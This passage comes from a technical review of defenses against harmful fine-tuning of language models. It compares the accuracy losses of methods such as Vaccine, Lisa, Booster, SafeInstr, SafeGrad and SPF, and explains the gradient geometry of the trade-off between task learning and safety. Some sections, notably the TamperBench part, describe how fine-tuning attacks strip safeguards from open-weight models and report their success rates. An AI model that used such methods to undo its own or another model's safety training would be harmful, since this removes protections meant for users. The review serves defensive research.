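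They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller reasoning model, with three safety datasets. Reasoning accuracy is an average over GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each cell gives this average, then the harmful score:

| Safety data | Original wording | Model's own wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% / 55.1 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% / 1.2 | 48.7% / 1.9 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% / 17.1 | 44.1% / 4.8 |
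| R1-ACT | 21.1% / 40.0 | 42.3% / 39.9 |

Rewriting recovers 77% of the lost accuracy for DirectRefusal and 58% for R1-ACT, with almost no change in the harmful score. For STAR-1 it recovers only 20%, though the model becomes safer. The remaining losses of 9 to 16 points would be too large for most customers who need the model to reason.

Xie and colleagues also found that reasoning accuracy fell as they added safety data in its original wording and rose as they replaced more of it with rewritten text. This supports their explanation, but rewriting also replaces DirectRefusal's single fixed thought with varied ones, and the variety alone might help. A low starting score also weakens the averages. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has had no reasoning training. The 5,000-token limit may have cut off some answers.

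Other researchers change the training method. Huang and colleagues used only supervised training, in which the model imitates given answers, and they caution that reinforcement learning might behave differently. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses reinforcement learning after a short supervised warm-up. The model writes its own answers to moderately difficult prompts and receives rewards that a program can check. The stated aim is to improve safety without lowering general capability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier remedies reduced the tax but left a slight loss.

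A simpler remedy would be to use less safety data. Xie and colleagues report that ten examples were enough to make a reasoning model refuse effectively, which is close to the result of one-shot patching on ordinary chat models. Most of the 1,000 examples in the *Safety Tax* experiments may therefore have lowered reasoning accuracy without making the model much safer.

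## The same defenses tested by other researchers

Nearly all the figures so far come from researchers testing their own defenses. They chose the model, the task and the settings, and they had more reason to tune their own method than the ones they compared it with. Tests by other researchers are better evidence of how much a defense lowers task accuracy, but there are fewer of them, and two of the largest report general capability instead of accuracy on the customer's task.

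### SafeTuneBed

Published results are hard to compare across defenses because the tests often use different datasets. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain and colleagues looked at 24 defenses from the preceding year and found that over 60% were tested on a combination of datasets that no other defense shared. If one defense loses a point of accuracy on film reviews and another loses four on arithmetic, the difference may come from the tasks rather than the defenses.

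Other researchers built a toolkit that runs the same tests on every defense and tried it on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The training data came from seven public datasets, including SST-2, AG News, GSM8K, SAMSum and Alpaca, with harmful ratios (p) of 0, 0.05 and 0.3. MMLU accuracy stayed near 46% for plain LoRA and for Lisa at every ratio. It was between 44% and 46% for Vaccine at p = 0.3. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a two-point drop is larger than the sampling error, but few customers would notice it.

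These scores measure general capability, so they don't show how much a defense lowers accuracy on the customer's task. Hossain and colleagues write that they also scored each model on held-out examples of its task, but they report only MMLU, MT-Bench and safety scores.

The safety scores depend heavily on whether the fine-tuning data contains harmful examples. With 30% harmful data, the attack success rate reached more than 62% for plain LoRA, 41–58% for Vaccine and 49% for Lisa. With clean data, Lisa had the highest rate, at up to 39%, while the other two ranged from 12% to 25%. A provider that applied Lisa to every customer might therefore make models fine-tuned on clean data less safe.

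Vaccine probably had little effect on safety or capability because Hossain and colleagues set its perturbation limit, ρ, to 0.1. In Huang and colleagues' own sweep, that setting gave no protection, and the harmful score began to fall only at ρ = 2. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested something close to ordinary safety training. At a higher ρ, Vaccine might have given more protection but reduced capability more.

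### TamperBench and general capability

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) expanded this toolkit to test open-weight models. They wrote their own versions of seven alignment-stage defenses: Booster, T-Vaccine, TAR, CRL, CTRL, RSN-Tune and SDD. They applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, mostly with the settings from the original papers. They also tested five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released.

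To measure general capability, they used 560 questions from MMLU-Pro. Each question has up to ten possible answers, so guessing gives about 10%. The table shows how far some of the defenses lowered the score before anyone had attacked or fine-tuned the model:

| Defense | Model | Change in MMLU-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|
| T-Vaccine and CTRL, original settings | Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct | about −30 to −40 |
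| TAR, released model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | about −27 |
| CRL, released model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | about 0 |
| Booster, original settings | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −14 |
| Booster, tuned settings | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −8 |
| TAR variant, original settings | Llama-3-8B | −13 |
| TAR variant, tuned settings | Llama-3-8B | −7 |

The margin of error for two independent samples of 560 questions is between 5 and 6 points at these scores. Every loss in the table is larger than that, but the improvement from tuning is only just distinguishable from noise.

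T-Vaccine and CTRL left the Llama models with scores of 7–9%, no better than guessing. The T-Vaccine model usually copied a worked example from the prompt, stopped before giving an answer or answered wrongly. Without worked examples it still scored 7%, partly because it refused harmless questions. When Hossain and colleagues trained a model on the same data as the CTRL model but without CTRL's rewriting, it scored 3%, so the data or the training settings probably caused the low accuracy.

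Some of TAR's loss comes from the format of its answers. The model failed to give the letter of an option in 22% of its responses, and the scoring program counted those as wrong. When a judge model graded the responses instead, the score rose from 18% to 24%, still far below the other released models, which scored 40% or more. TAR also lost accuracy in Tamirisa and colleagues' own results, falling from 67.3% to 54.7% on MMLU.

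Errors in reimplementing the defenses could also explain poor scores, so Hossain and colleagues checked several of their versions against the original results. With T-Vaccine on Llama-2-7B and 10% harmful data, they got a task accuracy of 91.2% and a harmful score of 7. Liu and colleagues had reported 92.4% and 15.0 for what appears to be the same test, on the film reviews in SST-2. The published accuracy therefore holds up on the original model and task, but the same defense ruined the general ability of Llama-3-8B. Liu and colleagues could easily have missed such damage, because after fine-tuning they measured only accuracy on the customer's task, and a model can do well on film reviews while being useless for most other things.

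### Protection that does not last

Hossain and colleagues then tried to remove each model's safeguards in nine ways, searching over 40 training configurations for most attacks. For each attack, they recorded the highest StrongREJECT score (from 0 for safe to 1 for harmful) among the configurations that kept at least 90% of the model's MMLU-Pro score. Without the MMLU-Pro requirement, an attack could appear to succeed even if it left the model too damaged to give useful help.

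The alignment-stage defenses largely failed to lower the average score across the malicious attacks, which was 0.85 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct without a defense. With Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune or SDD, this model and Qwen3-8B stayed within 0.04 of their undefended scores. TAR lowered the score to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. With T-Vaccine or CTRL, the Llama models still scored at least 0.70, despite losing much of their capability.

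A small loss of accuracy means little when protection fails like this, since a defense that does nothing wouldn't reduce accuracy either. A stronger version of the same defense may also lose much more accuracy. In the sweeps of Vaccine and Antidote, accuracy fell faster as the defense got stronger, so if a setting loses one point but fails after longer training, the setting that would survive that training may lose far more than one point. With Booster at its original settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 14 points on MMLU-Pro and was about as easy to make harmful as before.

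This test is harsher than any attack a fine-tuning service faces. Someone who has downloaded a model controls the learning rate and the number of steps and can train on harmful data alone, whereas a service limits the training and can screen the file. Hossain and colleagues therefore also ran a milder attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. In batches of 16, that is about one pass over 1,000 examples. Most tests in the papers that introduced the defenses used more training and more harmful data.

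They tuned Booster and a simplified version of TAR against this milder attack. Tuned Booster lowered the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The TAR variant lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also reduced the loss of capability in five of six cases. Against the full-strength version of the attack, every score was still at least 0.82. Booster can protect some models from light contamination, but with a moderate loss of general capability.

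### Re-runs with task accuracy

Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak to Protect*, provide the broadest set of re-runs that includes the customer's task. They have a stake in the outcome because they compared other defenses with their own, Buffer-and-Reinforce. In this method, the provider attaches a temporary adapter that already makes the model comply with harmful requests, so that harmful examples in the customer's file have little further effect. After training, the provider removes this adapter and merges a safety adapter into the customer's adapter.

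They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples with a harmful ratio of 0.1. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the harmful score:

| Defense | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% / 79.4 | 87.8% / 78.2 | 68.4% / 75.2 |
| SafeInstr | 95.0% / 17.6 | 86.6% / 16.1 | 69.8% / 21.5 |
| Lisa | 94.6% / 27.8 | 82.9% / 39.5 | 69.1% / 26.8 |
| AsFT | 94.7% / 56.4 | 81.0% / 24.0 | 68.3% / 26.0 |
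| Safe LoRA | 86.8% / 22.2 | 79.8% / 31.8 | 72.8% / 26.0 |
| Antidote | 93.5% / 28.3 | 82.3% / 28.8 | 74.7% / 25.3 |
| Panacea | 89.8% / 73.4 | 86.6% / 53.7 | 65.5% / 41.0 |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 93.8% / 10.2 | 88.0% / 7.5 | 77.5% / 8.4 |

Antidote lost 2.3 points on SST-2 and 5.5 on AG News, close to the 1.8 and 4.7 it lost in its designers' tests. AsFT lost 6.8 points on AG News, where it had originally gained half a point. Panacea lost 6.0 points on SST-2, up from 1.2 in the original tests, and gave almost no protection. Safe LoRA lost 9.0 points on SST-2 and 8.0 on AG News, far more than the one or two points it lost on dialogue summaries. LDIFS, which penalizes drift in the model's hidden embeddings, scored 72.5% on AG News, a loss of 15.3 points. The margin of error is about 2 to 3 points on SST-2 and 3 to 4 on AG News, so most of the larger losses are probably real.

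SafeInstr does well again. With 100 safety examples added to the 1,000 in the customer's file, it loses 0.8 points on SST-2 and 1.2 on AG News, and it has the lowest harmful score of the six older defenses in the table on every task. LDIFS had slightly lower harmful scores on SST-2 and GSM8K (15.0 and 17.2), but it lost more accuracy on both classification tasks. Mixing in safety examples is the simplest defense in the table, and its low cost survives the re-run. (The test doesn't measure over-refusal, the main drawback of this defense in earlier experiments.)

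Surprisingly, five of the seven defenses in the GSM8K column beat undefended fine-tuning. The same thing happened in the *Surgery* experiments with the same model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 62.8% before any fine-tuning, and undefended training added only 5.6 points. Another version of Llama-3-8B, with extra safety training, scored 73.5% before fine-tuning and 70.6% after. Fine-tuning on GSM8K's short written solutions can evidently make a capable model worse at arithmetic, so a defense that limits how much the model learns from them may improve its score.

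Ham and colleagues explain the gain from their own method differently. They think even clean data pushes the weights in directions that damage safety, and that suppressing those directions makes training more stable. They also checked whether the undefended model had too little data. With 7,000 clean problems it reached 71.0%, compared with 77.1% for Buffer-and-Reinforce, so more data didn't close the gap. They varied the number of passes for their own method but report no search over learning rates for the undefended model. Its learning rate was 0.00001, which is low for an adapter, and a better-trained baseline might have removed part of the gain.

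One of their tests used a model with more room to improve, a version of Llama-3-8B hardened by a method called ReFAT. It scored 40.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 68.9% after undefended fine-tuning. With Buffer-and-Reinforce it reached 71.1%, so the defense didn't prevent the model from learning. This is good evidence for the method, although the method's designers ran the test.

A defense can preserve task accuracy while failing to protect the model. As the harmful ratio rose from 0 to 0.5, Lisa's GSM8K accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the undefended model's, but its harmful score rose from 14.7 to 64.0, by which point it had lost most of its protection. SafeInstr followed the same pattern, with its harmful score rising from 7.9 to 66.3. Ham and colleagues kept the number of safety examples at 100, so a provider that added more might have done better.

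### Four defenses as baselines in later papers

The next table lists results for Vaccine, Booster, RepNoise and Lisa from papers that used them as baselines. Scores are task accuracy, except for summaries, which are measured by ROUGE-1.

| Defense | Source of the re-run | Model | Task | Harmful ratio | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | T-Vaccine paper | Llama-2-7B | SST-2 | average of five | 94.4% | 91.6% |
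| Vaccine | Safe LoRA paper | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Summaries | 0.09 | 50.7 | 48.5 |
| Vaccine | Ham and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | GSM8K (inferred) | 0.1 (inferred) | not reported | 27.4% |
| Booster | *Antibody* | Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 0.2 | 10.9% | about 16% |
| Booster | Ham and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | GSM8K (inferred) | 0.1 (inferred) | not reported | 40.0% |
| RepNoise | Ham and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | GSM8K (inferred) | 0.1 (inferred) | not reported | 37.9% |
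| Lisa | Antidote paper | Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 0.2 | 23.1% | 13.6% |
| Lisa | *Safety Anchor* | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.1 | 82.8% | 72.2% |
| Lisa | *Surgery* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 0.1 | 64.7% | 69.5% |
| Lisa | Ham and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 0 | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Lisa | Ham and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AG News | 0.1 | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Lisa | Ham and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B-it | GSM8K | 0.1 | 80.0% | 79.7% |
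| Lisa | Ham and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSM8K | 0.1 | 79.6% | 80.9% |

Some of these re-runs are not independent. Tiansheng Huang, lead author on both Vaccine and Lisa, also co-wrote the T-Vaccine and Antidote papers.

Lisa's effect on GSM8K accuracy ranges from a loss of more than ten points to a gain of nearly five, so no single number can represent it. The learning rate alone can account for a range of about that size. In the Antidote paper, Lisa's 9.5-point loss at a learning rate of 0.00001 disappeared when the rate was ten times higher, but so did most of its protection.

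Ham and colleagues report scores of 27.4% for Vaccine, 40.0% for Booster and 37.9% for RepNoise, compared with 77.5% for their own method. They don't name the task, but 77.5% matches their GSM8K result at a harmful ratio of 0.1, their default test. The comparison isn't fair, because the 77.5% comes from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which could already solve most of the problems, while they describe the model used for the other three only as Llama-3-8B. If that was the base model, much of the gap may come from the difference in starting models. They also give no result for a Llama-3-8B with ordinary safety training, so nobody can calculate from these scores how much accuracy the three defenses lose.

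Comparing the three defenses with each other is more informative. Vaccine scored 12.6 points below Booster, which exceeds the margin of error of about 4 points for 1,000 questions. If ordinary safety training would have done at least as well as Booster, Vaccine lost at least 12.6 points of arithmetic accuracy, compared with one to three points in its designers' tests on Llama-2-7B. All three defenses also protected poorly, with harmful scores of 57 to 61.

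### Why the results differ

How much a model has left to learn probably affects the accuracy loss more than the task's difficulty does. GSM8K's arithmetic seems harder than sorting AG News items into four topics, but seven of the eight rival defenses in Ham and colleagues' tests reduced accuracy more on AG News. Llama-3-8B-Instruct could solve most GSM8K problems before fine-tuning, but it had to learn at least the expected labels for AG News. The original Llama-2-7B tests showed the opposite pattern, because that model could hardly do arithmetic.

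The results may differ partly because the later tests used newer models. T-Vaccine's published accuracy was maintained on Llama-2-7B, while the collapse in general capability occurred on Llama-3-8B. A more capable model can lose more capability when a provider trains it for many passes on refusals. But Hossain and colleagues report this collapse only for the Llama models, not for Qwen3-8B, which is newer still. The cause could be using Llama-3 with settings that Liu and colleagues had chosen for older models.

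Poor tuning is the explanation with the most direct evidence. *TamperBench* found that a search over settings reduced Booster's loss of general capability from 14 points to 8. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* warns that Vaccine and Booster need careful tuning, and that bad settings can make the defense fail or the training unstable. When Ham and colleagues varied the strength of Lisa's penalty, the harmful score ranged from 73.6 to 26.8 and accuracy from 66.9% to 70.8%. They then used the setting that best balanced the two, while many papers do less to tune the defenses they compare against.

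However, they report a search for only six of the defenses, and Vaccine, Booster and RepNoise aren't among them. They also seem to have tuned on GSM8K with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and kept the settings for other tasks and models. That might explain the results on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, where AsFT scored 58.0% and Safe LoRA 56.8%, compared with 79.6% for the undefended model. Hsu and colleagues had needed to replace a much larger share of layers on Llama-3 than on Llama-2, so a Safe LoRA threshold chosen for one model could well damage another. (The Safe LoRA figure may also be a misprint, because the paper gives an average of 79.4% over three models whose listed scores average 69.5%.)

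Ham and colleagues also argue that the alignment-stage defenses did poorly because they overfit to the provider's harmful examples, which in these tests come from a different collection than the customer's. This is realistic, since a provider can't know what a customer will upload, and it may well explain the high harmful scores. It is less clear why unfamiliar harmful data would lower accuracy on arithmetic. To explain that, Ham and colleagues cite earlier work, which found that alignment-stage defenses often leave the model with weights that are a poor starting point for learning new tasks.

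On balance, tuning and the choice of starting model explain more of the variation than the tasks do. A defense that works after a careful search for settings may still be a poor choice for a service with thousands of customers, because the provider can't repeat the search for every file. Accuracy loss at one fixed setting across many tasks is therefore a more useful measure. By that measure, SafeInstr has one of the best records among the older defenses in these re-runs, as long as the harmful ratio stays low.

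### Gaps in the models, tasks and data

These three sets of re-runs cover defended models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Ham and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion, but only with their own method and undefended fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues attacked two larger models without added defenses, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and found them about as easy to compromise as the 8B versions. The best evidence on larger defended models therefore still comes from researchers testing their own methods, such as one-shot patching on a 70B model and on GPT-4.1, and a provider of a frontier model would have to extrapolate from independent tests on much smaller models.

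The re-runs also cover a narrow range of tasks, and almost all their accuracy figures come from film reviews, news topics and school arithmetic. *SafeTuneBed* includes summaries and SQL in its training data but reports no scores for those tasks. The re-runs rarely measure over-refusal either. The *TamperBench* toolkit includes XSTest, an over-refusal test, but the main results don't use it.

Repeated runs are more common in these tests than in the older papers, and they show that one run isn't enough. Over three runs at p = 0.1, the standard deviation of GSM8K accuracy was 0.9 points without a defense and 2.7 with Panacea. Safety varied far more than accuracy. With Antidote at p = 0.3, the harmful score averaged 45.4 with a standard deviation of 19.8, so a provider could get a fairly safe model or a very unsafe one from the same settings. Ham and colleagues' comparisons across tasks and models,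 which include the largest accuracy losses, seem to use single runs. *TamperBench* takes the highest score from 40 configurations, which tends to select lucky results and so slightly overstates the harm, with or without a defense.

All the re-runs use public datasets in which everyone agrees on what counts as a good answer. None of them trains a model on one person's preferences, such as how blunt it should be or how many warnings it should give. Defenses might well reduce accuracy more on that kind of task, because the preferences can conflict with what the defense protects. A nurse who wants plain answers about lethal doses, for example, is asking the model to change how it responds to dangerous requests, whereas judging whether a review is positive doesn't involve such requests. To test this, researchers would have to score the model against the person's own judgments and include requests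 close to the line between harmless and harmful.

The re-runs also used only open-weight models, so they can't show how much task accuracy customers lose because of a commercial service's safeguards. Outsiders can fine-tune a model through such a service, but they can't switch off its data filters or other protections to get an undefended baseline. The provider could easily measure the difference by training on the same clean files with and without its safeguards, several times each, and publish both sets of scores.

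## Theory and measurements of conflict between task learning and safety

Reported losses in task accuracy range from none to most of the gain a customer hoped to get from fine-tuning, so they don't settle whether some loss is unavoidable. That depends partly on whether learning the task and staying safe require opposite changes to the model's weights. Researchers can measure this at each training step and, when they find a conflict, use simple geometry to calculate how much task progress is lost by avoiding it.

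### The cost of a single step

The task gradient g lists how fast the loss on the customer's data rises as each weight increases. Training moves the weights the opposite way, from w to w − ηg, where η is the learning rate. The safety gradient s is the same list for the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts. For a small step,

change in task loss ≈ −η‖g‖²

change in safety loss ≈ −η(g · s)

where g · s is the sum of the products of matching entries. If g · s is negative, the step raises the safety loss, and the two gradients conflict. The cosine of the angle between them, g · s / (‖g‖ × ‖s‖), measures how strongly.

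A provider can remove the conflicting part of the task gradient:

g′ = g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s

The result is at right angles to s, so to a first approximation the step no longer affects safety. The task loss now changes by

−η(g · g′) = −η‖g‖² × (1 − cos²)

so the step loses a fraction cos² of its progress. Take g = (3, −1) and s = (0, 1). Their product is −1 and the cosine is −1/√10, or about −0.32. Removal leaves (3, 0), and the fall in task loss shrinks from 10η to 9η, a cost of 10%. Squaring makes mild conflicts very cheap. A cosine of −0.1 costs 1% of the progress and a cosine of −0.5 costs 25%, while at −1 nothing remains.

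### From one step to a whole training run

Losing 10% of a step doesn't have to reduce the final accuracy, because the provider can train for longer. It matters if the task needs the blocked direction. Consider two invented task losses:

L₁ = (w₁ + 3)²/2 + (w₂ − 1)²/2

L₂ = (w₁ + 3)²/2 + (w₂ − 10)²/20

Both losses have the gradient (3, −1) at w = (0, 0), so blocking changes to w₂ reduces the first step's improvement by 10% in either case. If the provider keeps blocking w₂, both models end at w₁ = −3 and w₂ = 0. The first loss falls from 5 to 0.5, which is 90% of the possible improvement, but the second falls only from 9.5 to 5, or 47%. Measuring the first gradient could not distinguish the two tasks. The share of each step's improvement lost to blocking also rises during training, because w₁ approaches its best value and w₂ makes up more of what is left to learn.

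Even the final loss doesn't determine accuracy, which depends only on whether the model's answers are right. With half of the improvement in loss, a model might classify nearly every film review correctly but solve very few arithmetic problems. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that Safe LoRA, which applies a cruder projection to the finished adapter, consistently lowered the accuracy of Llama models.

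### Gradient surgery

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the conflict on files with different proportions of harmful examples. The last row of the table shows the results of applying the squared-cosine formula to those measurements.

| Harmful ratio | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Progress lost by removal | none | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

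On clean data, the two gradients did not conflict on average. Even on purely harmful data, they were much closer to perpendicular than to opposite.

SafeGrad computes both gradients at every step, removes any conflicting part of g, and updates the weights with g′ + ρs. Adding the safety gradient can reduce task progress more than the removal alone. In the example with g = (3, −1), s = (0, 1) and ρ = 1, the update becomes (3, 1), and task progress falls from 9η to 8η. This further reduction is small while s is small. Early on, s should be small because Yi and colleagues define the safety loss as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original aligned model, which is zero until the model starts to drift.

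They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on 1,000 examples, using 100 safety examples for the defense. Each cell gives task accuracy and then the harmful score, averaged over harmful ratios from 0.05 to 0.25:

| Task | No defense | SafeInstr | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.3% / 49.4 | 94.5% / 22.8 | 93.7% / 4.0 |
| AG News | 86.7% / 42.0 | 86.7% / 20.0 | 85.9% / 3.9 |
| GSM8K | 60.0% / 33.2 | 56.2% / 20.9 | 66.2% / 3.8 |

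SafeGrad was less accurate than undefended fine-tuning at all five ratios on SST-2, by 0.1 to 0.9 points, so it probably does reduce accuracy slightly. The gain on GSM8K is less certain. Yi and colleagues describe a test set of 1,000 problems, but their GSM8K averages for all six methods are multiples of 0.2, as expected if each of the five tests used only 100 problems. With so few problems, a gain of six points could easily be noise.

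Gradient surgery probably accounts for only part of SafeGrad's protection. With 20% harmful data, SafeInstr had a harmful score of 32.7. SafeGrad scored 11.7 with an ordinary loss on the safety examples and 4.4 with the Kullback–Leibler loss. All three had accuracies within half a point of each other. The drop from 32.7 to 11.7 comes closest to isolating the effect of surgery, but SafeGrad also trains on a batch of safety examples at every step, whereas SafeInstr only mixes them into the fine-tuning data. Running SafeGrad with the same safety batches but without the projection would separate the two effects.

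Raising ρ from 0.5 to 100, which puts more emphasis on safety, lowered the harmful score only slightly, from 4.4 to 3.4, and reduced accuracy on SST-2 from 93.9% to 92.8%. The method's larger drawback is the computation it needs. The full version used almost four times as many gigabyte-hours (memory multiplied by time) as undefended fine-tuning.

### Why the trade-off gets harder as fine-tuning continues

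A customer with a difficult task may need many passes over the data, and defenses tend to weaken with each pass. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on clean SQL data. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% at the start to 28.5% after five passes and 45.0% after twenty. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, it still rose from 14.8% to 32.4% with the Lisa defense, and from 10.8% to 25.0% with DeepAlign, which limits changes to the first few tokens of an answer.

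Zhang and colleagues explain this by the shape of the two gradients. The ten largest components of the safety gradient held 85% to 90% of its squared size, compared with 32% to 48% for arithmetic and SQL. Safety therefore seems to depend on a few directions, while a task spreads its changes over many and keeps disturbing those few. (As with one-shot patching, part of this difference may come only from the shortness of refusals.)

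They also tracked the cosine between the task and safety gradients during training. It oscillated around zero and was often negative, even on arithmetic and SQL. This only partly supports their account of a persistent push away from safety, because steps with a positive cosine could cancel those with a negative one. Summing −η(g · s) over all steps and comparing the total with the actual rise in safety loss would show how much of the erosion comes from first-order conflict.

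Their defense, safety-preserving fine-tuning or SPF, takes these steps for each batch of the customer's data:

1. Compute the task gradient from the batch and the safety gradient from a single refusal.
2. If g · s is zero or positive, update the weights as usual.
3. Otherwise, arrange each gradient as a matrix and find the k strongest output directions of the safety gradient, U.
4. Replace the task gradient G with G − UUᵀG.

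This blocks more than SafeGrad does. SafeGrad removes one direction from the whole list of weights, while SPF removes everything the task gradient would do along k directions in each weight matrix, including parts that don't conflict. Yet the reported losses on clean data are tiny. Each cell gives the task score, then the attack success rate, after five passes:

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | No defense | SPF |
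|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 76.7 / 1.5% | 84.9 / 7.6% | 84.7 / 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 28.5 / 23.6% | 51.5 / 29.4% | 51.5 / 1.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 70.6 / 12.1% | 80.9 / 14.5% | 80.9 / 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SQL | 26.4 / 1.5% | 98.3 / 28.5% | 98.0 / 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, SQL | 12.8 / 23.6% | 85.6 / 34.5% | 85.1 / 4.2% |

Mistral kept its entire 23-point gain in arithmetic, which is good evidence that learning GSM8K doesn't require the blocked directions. Llama's arithmetic accuracy stayed above 84% in longer runs too, and the attack success rate stayed close to zero.

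Mistral's attack success rate fell from 23.6% to 1.8%, though a defense that only blocks harmful changes should at best leave safety where it was. Zhang and colleagues attribute such improvements to updates that agree with the safety gradient, which SPF lets through. The model may therefore also refuse harmless requests, which the main results don't test.

Blocking more directions eventually lowers task accuracy. With k = 10 directions blocked, SPF stopped almost all attacks on a Llama model trained on a mixture of arithmetic and harmful data. Accuracy declined gradually as k grew, and the drop was noticeable at 100 and 1,000. On the same mixture at the recommended setting, SPF scored 84.7%, compared with 84.9% for undefended fine-tuning, 83.2% for Lisa, 80.5% for Vaccine and 79.4% for RepNoise. The original model scored 76.7%, so SPF kept 98% of the improvement from undefended fine-tuning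 and RepNoise kept a third.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that blocking k of r directions worsens a standard guarantee on training by a factor of r/(r − k). For r = 4,096, the guarantee worsens by 0.2% when k = 10 and by 32% when k = 1,000. The proof assumes that the blocked directions are random and independent of the task gradient, but they found that the two gradients often conflict, which contradicts this assumption. The assumption also excludes a task like L₂, where training stops early because everything left to learn lies in the blocked direction.

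Neither the proof nor the projection fully describes the updates the software makes, because both SafeGrad and SPF use AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradient. Suppose the safety gradient is (1, 2) and the projected task gradient is (2, −1), at right angles to it. If AdamW scales both coordinates to the same size, the update becomes (1, −1). Its dot product with the safety gradient is −1, so the two conflict again.

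### Damage without an initial conflict

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, although Yi and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.02 on clean data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning must conflict with safety to damage it. They fine-tuned aligned models on harmless examples chosen for high conflict with safety, for low conflict, or at random. All three selections damaged safety to a comparable degree.

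They trace the damage to the last layers, where the model turns its internal representation of a request into an answer. After training on 100 harmless examples, the safety loss became 11.2 times as sensitive to the most damaging small change in one part of the final layer, while the loss on a set of science questions became only 1.2 times as sensitive. The model still seemed to detect harmful requests, and starting its answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the attack success rate. If the damage is mainly in the last layers, protecting safety may require preserving little of the model, which would fit the small accuracy losses from SPF and from anchoring the final hidden state.

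A conflict can also develop after training has started. In an invented example, the task loss is (w₁ − 1)²/2 + (w₂ − w₁)²/2, the safety loss is w₂²/2, and both weights start at zero. The task gradient is (−1, 0), so at first training changes only w₁ and doesn't affect safety. But as w₁ grows, the second term of the task loss makes w₂ grow too. After a short training time t, w₁ is about t, w₂ is about t²/2, and the safety loss is about t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by about 16. If a defense holds w₂ at zero, the task loss can fall only from 0.5 to 0.25, instead of to zero. The defense therefore prevents half the possible improvement, even though the task showed no conflict with safety at the start.

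Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove the general version. Early in training, the safety loss grows at least as fast as t⁴ under three conditions:

- Safety depends strongly on a small number of directions.
- The task gradient starts out nearly at right angles to them.
- The curvature of the task loss bends training toward them.

They also assume that the original model is already optimal on the safety data, though they show that weaker conditions suffice.

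The damage that Springer and colleagues call inevitable follows only if a real task meets the third condition. They don't measure whether one does, because computing the curvature takes too much compute, and their experiments don't test the t⁴ law. They measured how far finished updates overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the overlap mostly distinguished dangerous datasets from harmless ones, but with low-rank adapters it didn't clearly track harmfulness. One adapter result goes against inevitability, because Llama-3.2-3B was rated 1.10 for harmfulness after training on 100 GSM8K problems, compared with 1.11 before. Full fine-tuning on the same problems raised the rating to 1.38.

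Their result is a serious objection to defenses that choose the protected directions only once. SafeGrad and SPF recalculate theirs at every step. Some drift remains because each step has a finite length. Zhang and colleagues bound this drift by roughly the learning rate times the total improvement on the task, plus a term for noise, so smaller steps should reduce the drift. None of these results gives a minimum loss of accuracy for a defended model.

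### A bound based on overlapping data

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, do bound the cost to the task. They consider a provider that minimizes the task loss plus λ times the loss on its safety data, and define the capability gap as the resulting task loss minus the lowest possible one. They prove that

capability gap ≤ λ × Σ D(x) × KL(safe(x) ‖ task(x))

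The sum is over prompts x that occur in both datasets. D(x) is the frequency of x in the safety data, and the last factor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two datasets' distributions of answers to x.

The proof uses a hypothetical model that gives the task's answers to all task prompts and the safe answers to all others. This model does the task perfectly and is penalized only on shared prompts. Training minimizes the total loss, so the trained model's total loss can't be higher than this model's. If the datasets share no prompts, the gap is zero for any λ, and safety training doesn't reduce task performance.

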